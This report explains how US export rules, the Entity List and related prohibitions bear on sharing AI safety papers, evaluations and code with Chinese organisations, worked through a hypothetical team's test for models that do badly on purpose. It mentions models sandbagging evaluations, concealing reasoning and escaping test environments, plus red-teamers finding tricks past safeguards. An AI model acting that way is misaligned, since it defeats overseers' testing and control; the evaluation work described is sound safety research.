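# Published Research and Open-Source Exclusions in US Export Rules as a Route for AI Safety Exchange with China

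## What the export rules cover and what safety material is exchanged

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of goods, software and technology with civilian uses, including "dual-use" items that also have military uses. Since October 2022 they have restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. They do not cover information that its owner has made public, or the results of research that scientists are free to publish and intend to publish.

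Those two exclusions matter for AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. American and Chinese organisations build most of the world's leading AI models, and much of what they could usefully share about the models' dangers is information, such as papers, testing methods and code. Once a US researcher posts a paper on the internet, engineers at a Chinese company blacklisted by Washington can read it without anyone needing to ask permission. The paper's legal position is less simple while it is still an unpublished draft.

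### The EAR and BIS

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the EAR. *U.S. Export Controls*, an International Trade Administration guide for companies that trade with China, describes one arm of BIS that processes licence applications, advises exporters and drafts rule changes, and another that monitors compliance. BIS officials also visit foreign recipients of US goods to check that they are reliable and are using the goods as promised. The EAR fills parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Each section number begins with its part number, so § 734.7, which defines "published", is in part 734, on scope.

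BIS's *Determine what is subject to the EAR* lists other agencies that also control exports. The State Department controls arms and defence services. The Treasury enforces embargoes, restricts the services that Americans may provide to certain foreigners, and keeps the SDN List of blocked persons, with whom Americans may not deal. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cover nuclear technology, materials and equipment. Information outside the EAR can therefore still fall under another agency's rules. For AI safety, the SDN List is the most likely obstacle, because its restrictions depend almost entirely on who the recipient is rather than on the paper's subject.

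Much of what BIS has written about China in recent years concerns computing hardware. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule in force since 19 November 2026 adds a licence requirement for advanced computing items used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Safety researchers rarely ship chips to each other, but the EAR is still relevant to their exchanges because it covers technology as well as goods.

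### Exports and licences

Under the EAR, BIS defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A blueprint is the standard example, and a document that explains how to train a model might be another. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, whether or not anyone has published it.

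The simplest kind of export is sending an item out of the United States, whether by crate or by email. *Part 734*, the part of the EAR on scope, also covers giving a foreign person inside the United States access to technology or source code. BIS calls this a "deemed export" and treats it as an export to that person's country. Technology is "released" when it reaches the foreign person. This can happen when they inspect something that reveals the technology or learn about it in conversation, so explaining a controlled process to them at a whiteboard may be an export.

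A licence is permission from BIS for an export or another regulated activity. Under BIS's *Part 736*, a person may export to China without a licence unless the regulations affirmatively require one. Where they do, the exporter may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing authorisation for exports that meet stated conditions. Exports that need a licence can also be approved. The International Trade Administration describes the general policy for China as approving items for civil users and civil uses, with a presumption of denial for military-intelligence and weapons-related items.

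According to BIS's *Part 732*, whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

The exporter answers the first question by classifying the item, usually without help from BIS, and remains responsible if the answer is wrong. Each entry on BIS's Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). According to BIS's *Classify your item*, the first of its five characters is a digit for the broad category, the second is a letter for the product group, and the last three identify the particular entry. For instance, 0A979 covers police helmets and shields. The letter D stands for software and E for technology, so an ECCN with an E covers know-how. Each entry also gives the government's reasons for controlling the item. The exporter looks up those reasons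 on a country chart, and a cross in the cell for China means that the export needs a licence unless an exception applies.

Items that are subject to the EAR but not described by any entry on the list belong to a residual class called EAR99. The International Trade Administration's *Export Control Classification # (ECCN) and (EAR99)* notes that most of what the EAR covers falls into this class, and that it generally consists of low-technology consumer goods. Sophisticated research can also fall into it if no entry on the list describes that research.

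EAR99 items usually travel without a licence, but an exporter may need one if the item is going to an embargoed country, a restricted recipient or a prohibited use. China is not under a comprehensive US embargo like those on Cuba and Iran, so whether an EAR99 document sent to Beijing needs a licence depends on the recipient and the use. Exports to organisations on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations subject to additional licence requirements, generally need a licence even when the item is EAR99, although some listings are narrower. Sending the same file to two companies in Beijing may therefore require a licence for one and not the other.

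### What "subject to the EAR" means

These rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR", BIS's term for everything within its jurisdiction. Under § 734.3, the term covers every item located in the United States, every item of US origin wherever it is, and certain foreign-made items that contain American components or derive from American technology. Without exclusions, it would cover any technical paper written in California.

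BIS then removes several kinds of information and software from the rules' coverage. It excludes published material, material that results from fundamental research, teaching in a university's catalogue courses, and the contents of published patents. It also excludes some material released to develop technical standards, non-proprietary descriptions of systems, and a narrow class of telemetry data. Encryption software and files for making firearms follow special rules.

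If neither the item nor the activity is subject to the EAR, the person has no obligations under the EAR. The route for exchange with China depends on this rule. The Commerce Control List, the country chart and the Entity List determine which exports of covered items need a licence, so they do not apply to items outside the regulations. A published paper needs no ECCN, and it is not EAR99 either, because EAR99 is a class of items within the regulations. A Chinese firm on the Entity List and its employees may download the paper on the same terms as anyone else.

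Being subject to the EAR is different from needing a licence, and BIS warns in § 734.2 against confusing the two, as people often do. A document that is subject to the EAR can still go to China without a licence if it is classified EAR99 and neither the recipient nor the use is restricted. A lab that doesn't qualify for an exclusion therefore hasn't broken the law by that fact alone, but it does have to answer the five questions. This makes the exclusions most useful to a safety researcher when the information might match an entry on the control list or when the recipient is a listed firm.

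Even when the exclusions apply, US rules can still restrict the sender's conduct. General Prohibition Seven, in part 736 of the EAR, forbids US persons to support certain weapons programmes, or Chinese military intelligence, without a licence. It covers transfers of items that are *not* subject to the EAR, and in part 732 BIS tells US persons to check it even when their technology is publicly available. The prohibition applies when the sender knows that an act will support such work, or when BIS has told the sender that it will. Posting a safety paper for anyone to read falls well outside the prohibition, but emailing it to an institute that the sender knows serves Chinese military intelligence may not.

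The exclusions cover only the information itself. If a lab ships a server loaded with a public test suite to Shanghai, it still has to classify the server.

### Safety material and the people who receive it

American and Chinese researchers exchange material at different stages of completion. Some has been released as papers and technical reports, and some consists of earlier versions, such as drafts shared among co-authors, manuscripts under review, and slides for a talk. Readers who want to repeat the work in a paper often also need the evaluation method, which is the procedure for finding out what a model can do or tends to do; the dataset of questions or harmful requests put to the model; and the code that runs the test and scores the answers. A lab may be willing to explain how it tests for an ability but not to reveal how its own models scored.

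Model weights, a model's trained parameters, count as safety material when researchers use the model to study a danger or when the model does safety work, such as screening harmful requests. Unlike a paper, weights can be used directly, and their release is hard to undo. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Incident reports describe failures, such as a model that escaped its test environment or a user who persuaded it to ignore its safeguards. Companies have commercial and security reasons not to share these reports.

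The least formal exchange is a spoken remark, as when an engineer at a conference dinner mentions that a certain test gives false alarms, or that a training method made a model better at concealing its reasoning. Such a remark may save the listener months of work, and it may never appear in print. It can still be a release under the EAR, because BIS counts oral exchanges as well as written ones. The form of the material matters little. Section 734.7 lists manuscripts, presentations, datasets and algorithms together, and whether they count as published depends on the circumstances in which someone shares them.

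The recipients on the Chinese side are just as mixed. They include companies that build AI models, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, state-backed institutes, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, and universities, such as Tsinghua in Beijing. Officials of the two governments have also discussed AI risks with each other. Any of these organisations may be a "foreign person" as BIS defines the term, which covers companies, associations and government agencies as well as individuals. The Entity List can likewise include universities and institutes as well as companies. The categories overlap, since a professor may also advise a company, and an American who sends the professor a file may not know in which capacity the professor will read it.

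The last group is individual Chinese nationals who live abroad, many of whom work in American laboratories. US export rules treat a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa as a foreign person, but not one with a green card. This difference matters even when both work in the same laboratory.

### One evaluation, five ways to share it

At a hypothetical AI company in San Francisco, one team tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The team worries that a model may recognise a test and do badly on purpose, so it has developed a method for catching this. The testers give the model the same questions in two settings, one that looks like an examination and one that looks like ordinary work, and compare the scores. Then they train the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score on the remaining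 questions rises by more than that training could explain, the model probably had the ability all along.

The team now has a method, which one of its members could explain at a whiteboard in ten minutes. It has a report of forty pages, with results for several of the company's models, including one that the company has not released, and a few paragraphs on how the company trained that model. It also has the source code that runs the test. Nobody outside the company has seen any of this. The team thinks that Chinese developers ought to be running the same test, and it could share the work in several ways:

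1. It could post the report and the code on a public website.
2. It could send a draft of the report to a co-author at a Chinese university, with a view to publishing it together.
3. It could present the method and the results in a closed room, to thirty invited guests, some of them from Chinese companies and institutes.
4. It could show the code to a colleague in the San Francisco office, a Chinese citizen on a work visa.
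5. It could email the report and the code to a firm in Beijing, which may or may not be on the Entity List.

The technical content is nearly the same in all five acts, and each may convey it to a Chinese reader or listener. The question is which acts the exclusions protect and whether the team needs a licence for the others.

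## Which AI safety information counts as controlled technology

An export lawyer advising the San Francisco team would ask five questions about each thing it wants to share, in this order:

1. Is it technology or software, as the EAR defines those words?
2. If it is, does an exclusion apply, for example because the team has published it?
3. If no exclusion applies, which ECCN describes it, or is it EAR99?
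4. Who will receive it, and in which country?
5. What will the recipient use it for?

Checking in this order saves work because the team does not have to classify anything outside the EAR. The team may still have to consider use, though, because General Prohibition Seven covers some help to weapons programmes and Chinese military intelligence even when no regulated item is transferred.

### What makes information "technology"

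BIS's *Definitions of Terms* defines technology as "information necessary for the 'development,' 'production,' 'use,' operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul, or refurbishing" of an item. Entries on the control list can add other activities.

A risk-management principle, such as that a company should decide before training a model which test results would make it stop, hardly fits this definition. Nobody can use the principle to build, run or repair anything, and a company can train the same model without it. The same goes for advice about who in a company should have the power to halt a release, or how soon to tell a regulator about an accident. An American lab can explain such things privately to a Chinese firm, even one on the Entity List, without exporting technology, although the Treasury's rules on blocked persons would still apply.

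Evaluation methods are harder to classify. BIS defines "development" as all stages before serial production, including design research and the testing of prototypes. A method for testing a model before release therefore looks like information for developing the model. But the definition of technology requires the information to be "necessary", and a developer can finish a model without running the test. The definition does not settle how strictly to read "necessary", so a careful lab would treat an unpublished method as technology. The lab usually loses little by doing so because of how the control list works.

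BIS defines software as one or more programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression", which includes the code that runs a test and scores the answers. A spreadsheet of scores or a set of test questions is not a program, but the questions and their answers may contain technology.

### Why most safety know-how is EAR99

As the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* summarizes the rule, the control list covers technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items, so a document is not on the list merely because it contains technology. BIS reads "required" to cover only the portion of technology or software that is "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions".

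BIS illustrates this with an imaginary product that is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. A manufacturer who has techniques A, B and C can reach 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the manufacturer uses all five to make the controlled version.

Like technologies A, B and C, most AI safety know-how does not give a product the performance that makes it controlled. Engineers may use a cluster of controlled chips to train a model to refuse harmful requests, but their training recipe does not affect the chips' speed. Similarly, good experimental design helps a biologist who works on a dangerous virus, but it is not specific to that work. No entry on the control list specifically covers methods for making models honest or measuring their dangerous abilities. Cremean's student note *AI Export Controls* (*Berkeley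 Technology Law Journal*, 2025) finds that US controls have concentrated on the hardware that runs AI, and that the few controls on AI software are narrow and aimed at niche systems with closed weights.

Unpublished alignment and evaluation know-how is therefore usually EAR99. An American engineer could email an unpublished guide to detecting deception in language models to a Hangzhou company that is not on a US restricted-party list without a licence, unless the engineer knew of a prohibited use.

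Some safety tools have an ECCN but can still go to China without a licence. ECCN 4D993, in the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* (the eCFR is the government's online copy of federal regulations), covers software that uses mathematical techniques to prove or validate programs of more than 500,000 source-code instructions. Researchers who want mathematical guarantees about large software systems could well build such a tool. BIS controls it only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not by themselves require a licence for China under the country chart.

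### Biological evaluations

The clearest exception to the EAR99 rule is biology. Labs test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and a serious test has to come close to the dangerous knowledge itself. BIS (2023) lists the relevant ECCNs as 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354 for pathogens, toxins and related materials, and 1E001 and 1E351 for the related technology. The toxins ricin and saxitoxin are listed at 1C351.d.15 and 1C351.d.16. They moved there when BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added a related toxin, neosaxitoxin. A lab that classified its test questions before that change would have had to review them again.

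Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in the Lawfare article *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export controls can cover biosecurity evaluations of AI models. Testers prompt a model to design pathogen sequences and draft matching laboratory protocols, hold long conversations with it about weapon design, and record which tricks get past its safeguards. The prompts, transcripts and reports may contain proprietary information about how to produce a listed pathogen or toxin. Many of the world's best biosecurity experts are not Americans, and showing such a transcript to a foreign colleague is a deemed export even if the two share an office.

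Their examples involve close allies. A Canadian researcher at an AI lab designs prompts to draw out a protocol for making ricin, which may fall under the EAR. An American contractor shares a test about weaponising anthrax spores with a British employee of the lab. That may fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules on military items, which require authorisation for nearly every export of controlled data. A European academic at an American university reads a report on a model's dangerous abilities, and the report could come under either set of rules. One round of testing might need several authorisations from two agencies. Each can take a month or more, but competition pushes labs to finish testing within weeks. A lab can then delay its product, leave out the foreign experts or risk breaking the law.

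The difficulty under the EAR varies, as Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge. BIS requires no licence to send certain biological technologies to members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. It can also grant multi-year licences that cover repeated disclosures to named people. A lab whose foreign biologists are mostly British or Dutch may therefore have fewer problems with BIS than the examples suggest, and more with the State Department.

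China is not a member of the Australia Group, so a Chinese colleague does not benefit from that relief. The paper's proposed remedies would not help much either. It recommends that BIS and the State Department publish guidance on biological evaluations and create exceptions for approved organisations, and suggests limiting those exceptions to foreigners from specified low-risk countries. Washington would be unlikely to include China. The reforms would mainly make testing easier within the American alliance, and sharing detailed biological material with China would still require a licence.

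OpenAI made the same complaint in a submission to the White House on 27 October 2025, which named export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". According to Bloomfield and colleagues, OpenAI asked for general authorisations that would let AI companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. They take this as a sign that the obstacle is practical. The submission is some evidence of that, but OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules, and their article does not describe a particular test that a lab delayed or abandoned because of export controls.

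The authors also concede that the controls do some good. If a public model gave controlled biological information to a foreign user, its developer might be responsible for an unlicensed export, so companies have a reason to test what their models will reveal. The authors want BIS to strengthen this incentive while making the testing easier.

### Can a model's output be technology?

BIS's definition of technology does not exclude text written by a machine. The definition depends on what the information is necessary for and does not require a human author. If a model produced a working, unpublished method for making a listed toxin, the text would seem to be technology under ECCN 1E001, just as a chemist's notebook containing the same method would be.

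Models learn largely from public text, and an output that repeats what anyone can find in a journal is already published and outside the EAR. But Bloomfield and colleagues argue that a model trained entirely on public data can still combine facts in ways that no single source does, and that the combination may be new controlled information. Their argument is sound under the definition of published information, since showing a new protocol to one user in a chat window does not make it available to the public. Evaluations are meant to measure how often models produce such combinations.

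A transcript's classification also depends on its accuracy, because a garbled protocol that would produce nothing is not "peculiarly responsible" for producing anything. A lab therefore needs an expert to judge whether the instructions would work. If the best available expert is a foreign national, the lab may have to decide whether it can show them the transcript before it knows how the transcript is classified.

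It is also unclear who the exporter would be. BIS defines the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items out of the United States". The developer runs the servers, but the user chooses the question, and the developer may never see the answer. Bloomfield and colleagues treat the developer, or the company that deploys the model, as the responsible party. That is plausible for a chatbot hosted in California, but much less so when someone in Shanghai downloads open weights and runs them on a local computer, because the American developer then sends no output.

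The issue matters little in practice for most safety work. When a model summarizes an alignment method or writes code for scoring a test, the output is at most EAR99. The difficult cases are outputs on subjects that the control list already covers.

### Hacking tools

Labs also test whether models can break into computers, and here BIS draws a line in an unexpected place. Its name for the code that defeats a computer's protections is "intrusion software", a category that includes exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. According to BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), an unpublished exploit is generally EAR99, although military exploits may fall under the ITAR. The controls apply to the equipment and knowledge around it:

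- 4A005 covers systems designed to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and 4D004 covers software that does the same.
- 4D001.a covers software for developing or producing those systems and programs.
- 4E001.a and 4E001.c cover the associated technology, including technology for developing intrusion software.

Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* explains that these entries require a licence for every destination except Canada unless an exception applies.

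Suppose a lab puts a model in a practice network and tells it to break in. A description of the exercise and the scores would be EAR99 at most. A program the lab designed to launch the model's attacks and control the machines it captures could be classified as 4D004. A general framework for running AI agents probably would not be, since BIS does not treat software as "specially designed" if its makers developed it for general purposes. The makers need documents from the time of development to prove that, so keeping early design notes would help a lab.

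BIS excludes "vulnerability disclosure" from the technology controls in 4E001. The term means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. If an American lab's model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's software, the lab can explain the flaw and the attack to that company, and BIS would treat the explanation as EAR99. The Entity List still applies, however, so EAR99 status alone would not allow the lab to share an unpublished explanation with a listed company's engineers.

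The allowance for the tools themselves is narrower. Licence Exception ACE, which BIS created for cybersecurity exports, permits some exports to private recipients in China for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to an attack. It also covers a few favoured recipients, such as banks and subsidiaries of American companies. It generally excludes government users in China. BIS's definition of these users includes anyone acting on behalf of a body that performs a governmental function, which could cover a state-backed AI institute.

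### Chips and encryption

Some AI safety proposals involve hardware. Researchers have suggested that chips could report their location or how their owners use them, so that governments could verify an agreement to limit AI development. General information about such a proposal, shared with Chinese colleagues, would usually be EAR99 at most. Detailed designs are more likely to be on the control list. ECCN 4A090 covers computers and components that contain advanced AI chips, 4D090 covers software for developing or producing them, and 4E001 covers the related technology. Technology for making the chips themselves is in 3E001.

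The word "required" also limits what is controlled here. A small circuit that reports a chip's location does not make the chip fast, so instructions for building only that circuit may fall outside these entries. Instructions for fitting it into a particular advanced chip are likely to reveal the chip's design, which BIS wants to protect.

Encryption raises a similar problem. A lab might want to prove to a foreign inspector that it trained a model in a certain way without handing over the weights, and the schemes for this rely on cryptography. BIS classifies encryption software under 5D002 and encryption technology under 5E002. A published mathematical description of such a scheme would cause no difficulty, but software that implements it needs its own classification if it is exchanged privately.

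### End use, and help that involves no item

Part 744 of the EAR addresses what the recipient will do with the material, which the list-based rules leave open. According to BIS's *Control Policy End-User and End-Use Based*, §§ 744.2 to 744.4 restrict exports to certain nuclear, missile, and chemical or biological weapons activities. They apply to any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 documents.

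Section 744.21 concerns military users and military uses in China and some other countries. For China it has applied only to a specified set of items, which excludes most EAR99 safety material. Section 744.22, on military intelligence, is broader and also covers EAR99 items. An unpublished evaluation guide could therefore go to an ordinary Chinese software company without a licence, but not to one that the sender knows will use it for Chinese military intelligence.

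These sections all require an item that is subject to the EAR, but Section 744.6, which sets out General Prohibition Seven in detail, does not. BIS's 2024 proposal, *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls*, describes Section 744.6 as applying "even when such assistance does not involve any items subject to the EAR". Section 734.5, reproduced in Syfert's *Activities of U.S. and foreign persons subject to the EAR*, provides the legal basis by making the activities themselves subject to the EAR.

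Under § 744.6, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* (eCFR), a US person needs a licence to "support" certain end uses and end users. These include the development of nuclear explosive devices, missiles, and chemical or biological weapons, with some variation by country, and military-intelligence uses and users in China. Support includes moving foreign items between foreign countries and performing "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" one of these uses or users. In a non-AI example from Learn Export Compliance's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration*, a Polish company sells Polish paper products to Russian military intelligence, and its logistics manager, a dual US and Polish citizen, knowingly helps with the sale. The manager needs a licence even though the paper is outside the EAR.

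Section 744.6 could restrict an American safety researcher from advising a Chinese institute that the researcher knows works for military intelligence. Reviewing the institute's own evaluation plan could count as a service even if the researcher sent no document and disclosed no technology. Using only published material would not necessarily avoid the restriction. The section exempts published information and fundamental research from its restrictions on help with making advanced chips, but this exemption does not limit the general prohibitions. A private tutorial on a published paper could therefore count as support.

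Among China's military users, the rule covers only those in intelligence. This limit and the knowledge requirement keep it from restricting ordinary exchange. In 2024, BIS proposed extending the controls to other military and security users, but the text in force in August 2026 still named only military intelligence. Advice to another part of the Chinese military could instead fall under the ITAR's rules on defence services.

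For § 744.6, BIS counts citizens, permanent residents, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States as US persons. A Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco is therefore a US person when advising an institute in Beijing, even though the same engineer is a foreign person when a colleague shows them source code.

The breadth of "assist or benefit" also worries people who test models. Bloomfield and colleagues imagine an American who gets a model to describe steps towards modifying a pathogen for a weapon, then wonders whether that counts as helping to design one. They think it should not, and the text supports them, because § 744.6 requires a weapons activity for the support to benefit, and a test meant to prevent misuse has none. Still, they want BIS to confirm this, since researchers who read only the rule may not want to risk a criminal conviction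 by relying on that interpretation.

### The San Francisco team's materials

The team can now classify its work, assuming it has published nothing and no other exclusion applies. Its "report" and "code" consist of several different things.

| Material | Technology or software? | Likely class |
|---|---|---|
| The advice that labs should check whether models do badly on purpose | Hardly | Outside the EAR |
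| The method of comparing two settings and then training briefly on correct answers | Arguably technology | EAR99 |
| The models' scores | Probably neither | Outside the EAR, or EAR99 if the team is cautious |
| The paragraphs on how the company trained its unreleased model | Technology | EAR99 |
| The code that runs and scores the test | Software | EAR99 |
| Correct answers that explain how to produce a listed toxin | Technology | 1E001 |
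| A program built to deliver the model's attacks in the hacking test | Software | 4D004 |

The method trains the model on a few of the test's correct answers, so a complete package would include them, and some answers in the biological part may contain exactly the details that BIS controls. Sample transcripts in an appendix could contain such details too. If the team removes those answers and transcripts, along with the attack program, it can send the rest to an unlisted Chinese developer without a licence, provided that it knows of no prohibited use. The developer could still run the test with its own questions and answers. The EAR would also allow the team to send the developer the paragraphs on training, but the company may well want to keep them secret.

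The team can also ask BIS to classify any item it is unsure about. However, BIS warns in *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* that a classification is not a determination that the item is subject to the EAR, so the team would still have to work out for itself whether an exclusion applies.

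## What an Entity List designation forbids and what it leaves open

After the San Francisco team removes the toxin answers, the sample transcripts and the attack program, it can send the rest to most Chinese developers without a licence, unless the files are for a prohibited use. The team would need a licence to send the same files to a developer on the Entity List, and BIS would probably refuse one.

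### What § 744.11 requires

When BIS adds a Chinese AI organisation to the Entity List, it usually does so under § 744.11 of the EAR. That section requires an exporter to get a licence, "to the extent specified on the Entity List", whenever a listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediate consignee, the final consignee or the end user. Sending a draft to an unlisted university that will pass it to a listed firm therefore does not avoid the requirement.

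An Entity List entry gives the organisation's name, aliases and addresses, the items that need a licence, and the policy BIS will follow when someone applies. For Chinese AI developers, the licence requirement is usually "For all items subject to the EAR", which includes EAR99 items. The policy is often a "presumption of denial", meaning that BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Some entries carry a stricter "policy of denial". Licence exceptions are unavailable unless the entry allows them, so a lab could not rely on Licence Exception ACE to send a cybersecurity tool to a listed firm.

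An Entity List designation restricts only items "subject to the EAR," so it does not change who may read published papers and code.

The Entity List does not stop an American from meeting a listed lab's staff, listening to their results, buying their services or signing a joint statement with them. The licence requirement applies to what goes to the listed organisation. If a listed lab's engineer explains an unpublished test to an American in Beijing, the American needs no licence to listen. Sending back detailed suggestions for improving the test may require one, because the suggestions may be unpublished American technology.

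To list an organisation, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is far lower than the one for a criminal conviction. Under § 744.11, the risk can arise from circumstances outside the organisation's control, such as a host government preventing BIS from inspecting it. BIS cannot list US persons.

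A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, decides which organisations are on the Entity List. It adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. Removals do happen when policy favours them. The January 2025 notice that listed Zhipu, a Beijing AI developer, also removed three Indian nuclear organisations to support closer energy cooperation between the United States and India.

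BIS can also restrict exports to an organisation that is not on the Entity List. Under § 744.11(c), it may tell an individual exporter that it needs a licence to send specified items to a particular party, for example because the party is a front for a listed firm. Exporters call this an "is-informed letter", although BIS can give the notice by phone first and must then confirm it in writing within two working days.

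### Two emails from San Francisco

Suppose the team has published nothing and no other exclusion applies. It prepares two emails, each with the edited report and the code that runs the test. One is for a Beijing start-up that builds language models and is on no US list, and the other is for Zhipu, which is on the Entity List.

The team checks the start-up's legal name, in Chinese and English, against the US lists. It also checks the address, because BIS lists some addresses that it associates with a high risk of diversion, and the licence requirement applies to any organisation using them. The team asks what the start-up will do with the test and is told that it will test its own chatbot. Nothing suggests weapons work or military intelligence, so the team can send the email without a licence.

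The files remain subject to the EAR after they arrive because they are of US origin. If the start-up forwards them to Zhipu, that is an "in-country transfer", and the start-up itself needs a licence from BIS. The US government would find this requirement hard to enforce in Beijing. But if the team knew in advance that the files would go to Zhipu, it could not treat the start-up as the only recipient.

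The second email involves the same files, country and intended use, but the team needs a licence to send it because Zhipu is on the Entity List. An unpublished explanation of the method over a video call would raise the same problem.

Without a licence, the team can still give Zhipu its general advice about models that do badly on purpose, and probably the bare scores. It can also post the edited report and the code on a public website, where Zhipu's engineers can download them. Once the files are public, the team can email them to Zhipu too. Emailing them earlier is an unlicensed export, even if the team posts them the next day.

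Answering questions about the report after it is published is harder than publishing it. If a Zhipu engineer writes to ask why the brief training stage uses so few examples, the team can point to a passage in the report. But if the reason is that larger numbers gave misleading results, which the team never wrote up, saying so may release unpublished technology to a listed firm. Scientists learn a good deal from each other through such replies. The team could add the failed attempts to the public report, but that takes longer than replying, and the company may not agree to it.

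### The Chinese AI organisations on the list

The table gives the listings that matter most for AI safety exchange. Each date is when the listing took effect, except for Apex, where the table gives the month of publication.

| Organisation | Listed | Grounds | Policy on licence applications when listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, with 68 affiliates outside the US | 16 May 2019 | Alleged violations of US sanctions on Iran | Presumption of denial |
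| SenseTime, iFlytek, Megvii, Yitu, Hikvision and Dahua | 9 October 2019 | Enabling repression and surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang | Presumption of denial, with case-by-case review of a few protective items |
| Zhipu, with nine related companies | 16 January 2025 | Advancing China's military modernisation through AI research | Presumption of denial |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 25 March 2025 | Acquiring US items for military modernisation; developing AI models and chips for defence | Presumption of denial |
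| Six subsidiaries of Inspur, a server and cloud company | 25 March 2025 | Contributing to supercomputers for military use | Policy of denial |
| Apex, Alibaba's Singapore unit | November 2026 | Risk of diverting advanced chips | Presumption of denial |

The grounds for designation differ a good deal, and few concern a particular AI model. BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) relied on a US indictment that accused Huawei of 13 crimes, including sending goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without a licence. In *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS named SenseTime, iFlytek and the other companies alongside Xinjiang's police bureaus, and said the companies had enabled the bureaus' "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance".

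The 2025 listings came closer to AI research. The January notice in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, describes Zhipu and its related companies as advancing China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accused BAAI of acquiring and trying to acquire American items for the same purpose, and of developing large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". Each notice gives its reasons in a sentence or two and names no military project or customer, so outsiders cannot check the charges, though the government may have good evidence that it prefers to keep secret.

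BAAI's entry also has a "footnote 4" designation, which extends the licence requirement to certain foreign-made products of American technology. This matters mainly for chips and computers. A British researcher who writes an evaluation guide in London without American technology would not normally need a US licence to send it to BAAI, but would need one to forward the San Francisco team's unpublished report, which is of US origin.

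A sender who searches the Entity List only for the brand on a visitor's business card could miss a listed company. Zhipu's entry, as BIS published it, gives the aliases Zhipu AI and Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology, but not Z.ai, the brand the company now uses abroad.

A listing may cover only one part of a company. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports that BIS listed Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex, the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed and five other firms in South-East Asia over a "significant risk" of chip diversion, without saying that any diversion had occurred. Stanciuc's *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (2026) reports that Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and that it will fight the listing. The notice names Apex and not its parent, so it does not stop an American from sending an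 unpublished EAR99 guide to Alibaba's model developers in Hangzhou, though sending it to Apex would require a licence.

### DeepSeek

In 2025 the interagency committee approved adding the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The Trump administration then held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

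Reuters reported the story, citing two people familiar with the matter, and Qi (2026) retold it for Chinese readers in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*. By that account, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS at the Commerce Department, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese firms. A researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted that the government had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years. China's Foreign Ministry responded by repeating its objection to the list. Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quotes experts who called the delay a positive signal.

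That gap has since ended. The November 2026 additions were about chip diversion, however, and DeepSeek was not among the seven companies.

The committee's approval has no legal effect on exporters until BIS publishes a rule. While DeepSeek stays off the list, an American lab can send it an unpublished EAR99 evaluation method without a licence, subject to the usual checks on use and to any is-informed letter. This could change overnight, because BIS does not have to give notice or invite comments before it lists an organisation. Zhipu's listing took effect on the day its notice appeared in the *Federal Register*, and BAAI's took effect three days before its notice appeared. BIS gave exporters about a month to complete shipments already on board a carrier, but that does not help a researcher halfway through a correspondence. Anyone working with an unlisted developer needs to check the list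 each time they send something unpublished, not just at the start of the project.

### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

An Entity List entry traditionally covers only the organisation it names, not legally separate companies, even those the organisation owns. This is why BIS listed 68 Huawei affiliates in 26 countries and territories by name in 2019, as it thought Huawei would otherwise use them to get round the restrictions. It is also why BIS listed six Inspur subsidiaries separately, two years after it listed the parent group in March 2023.

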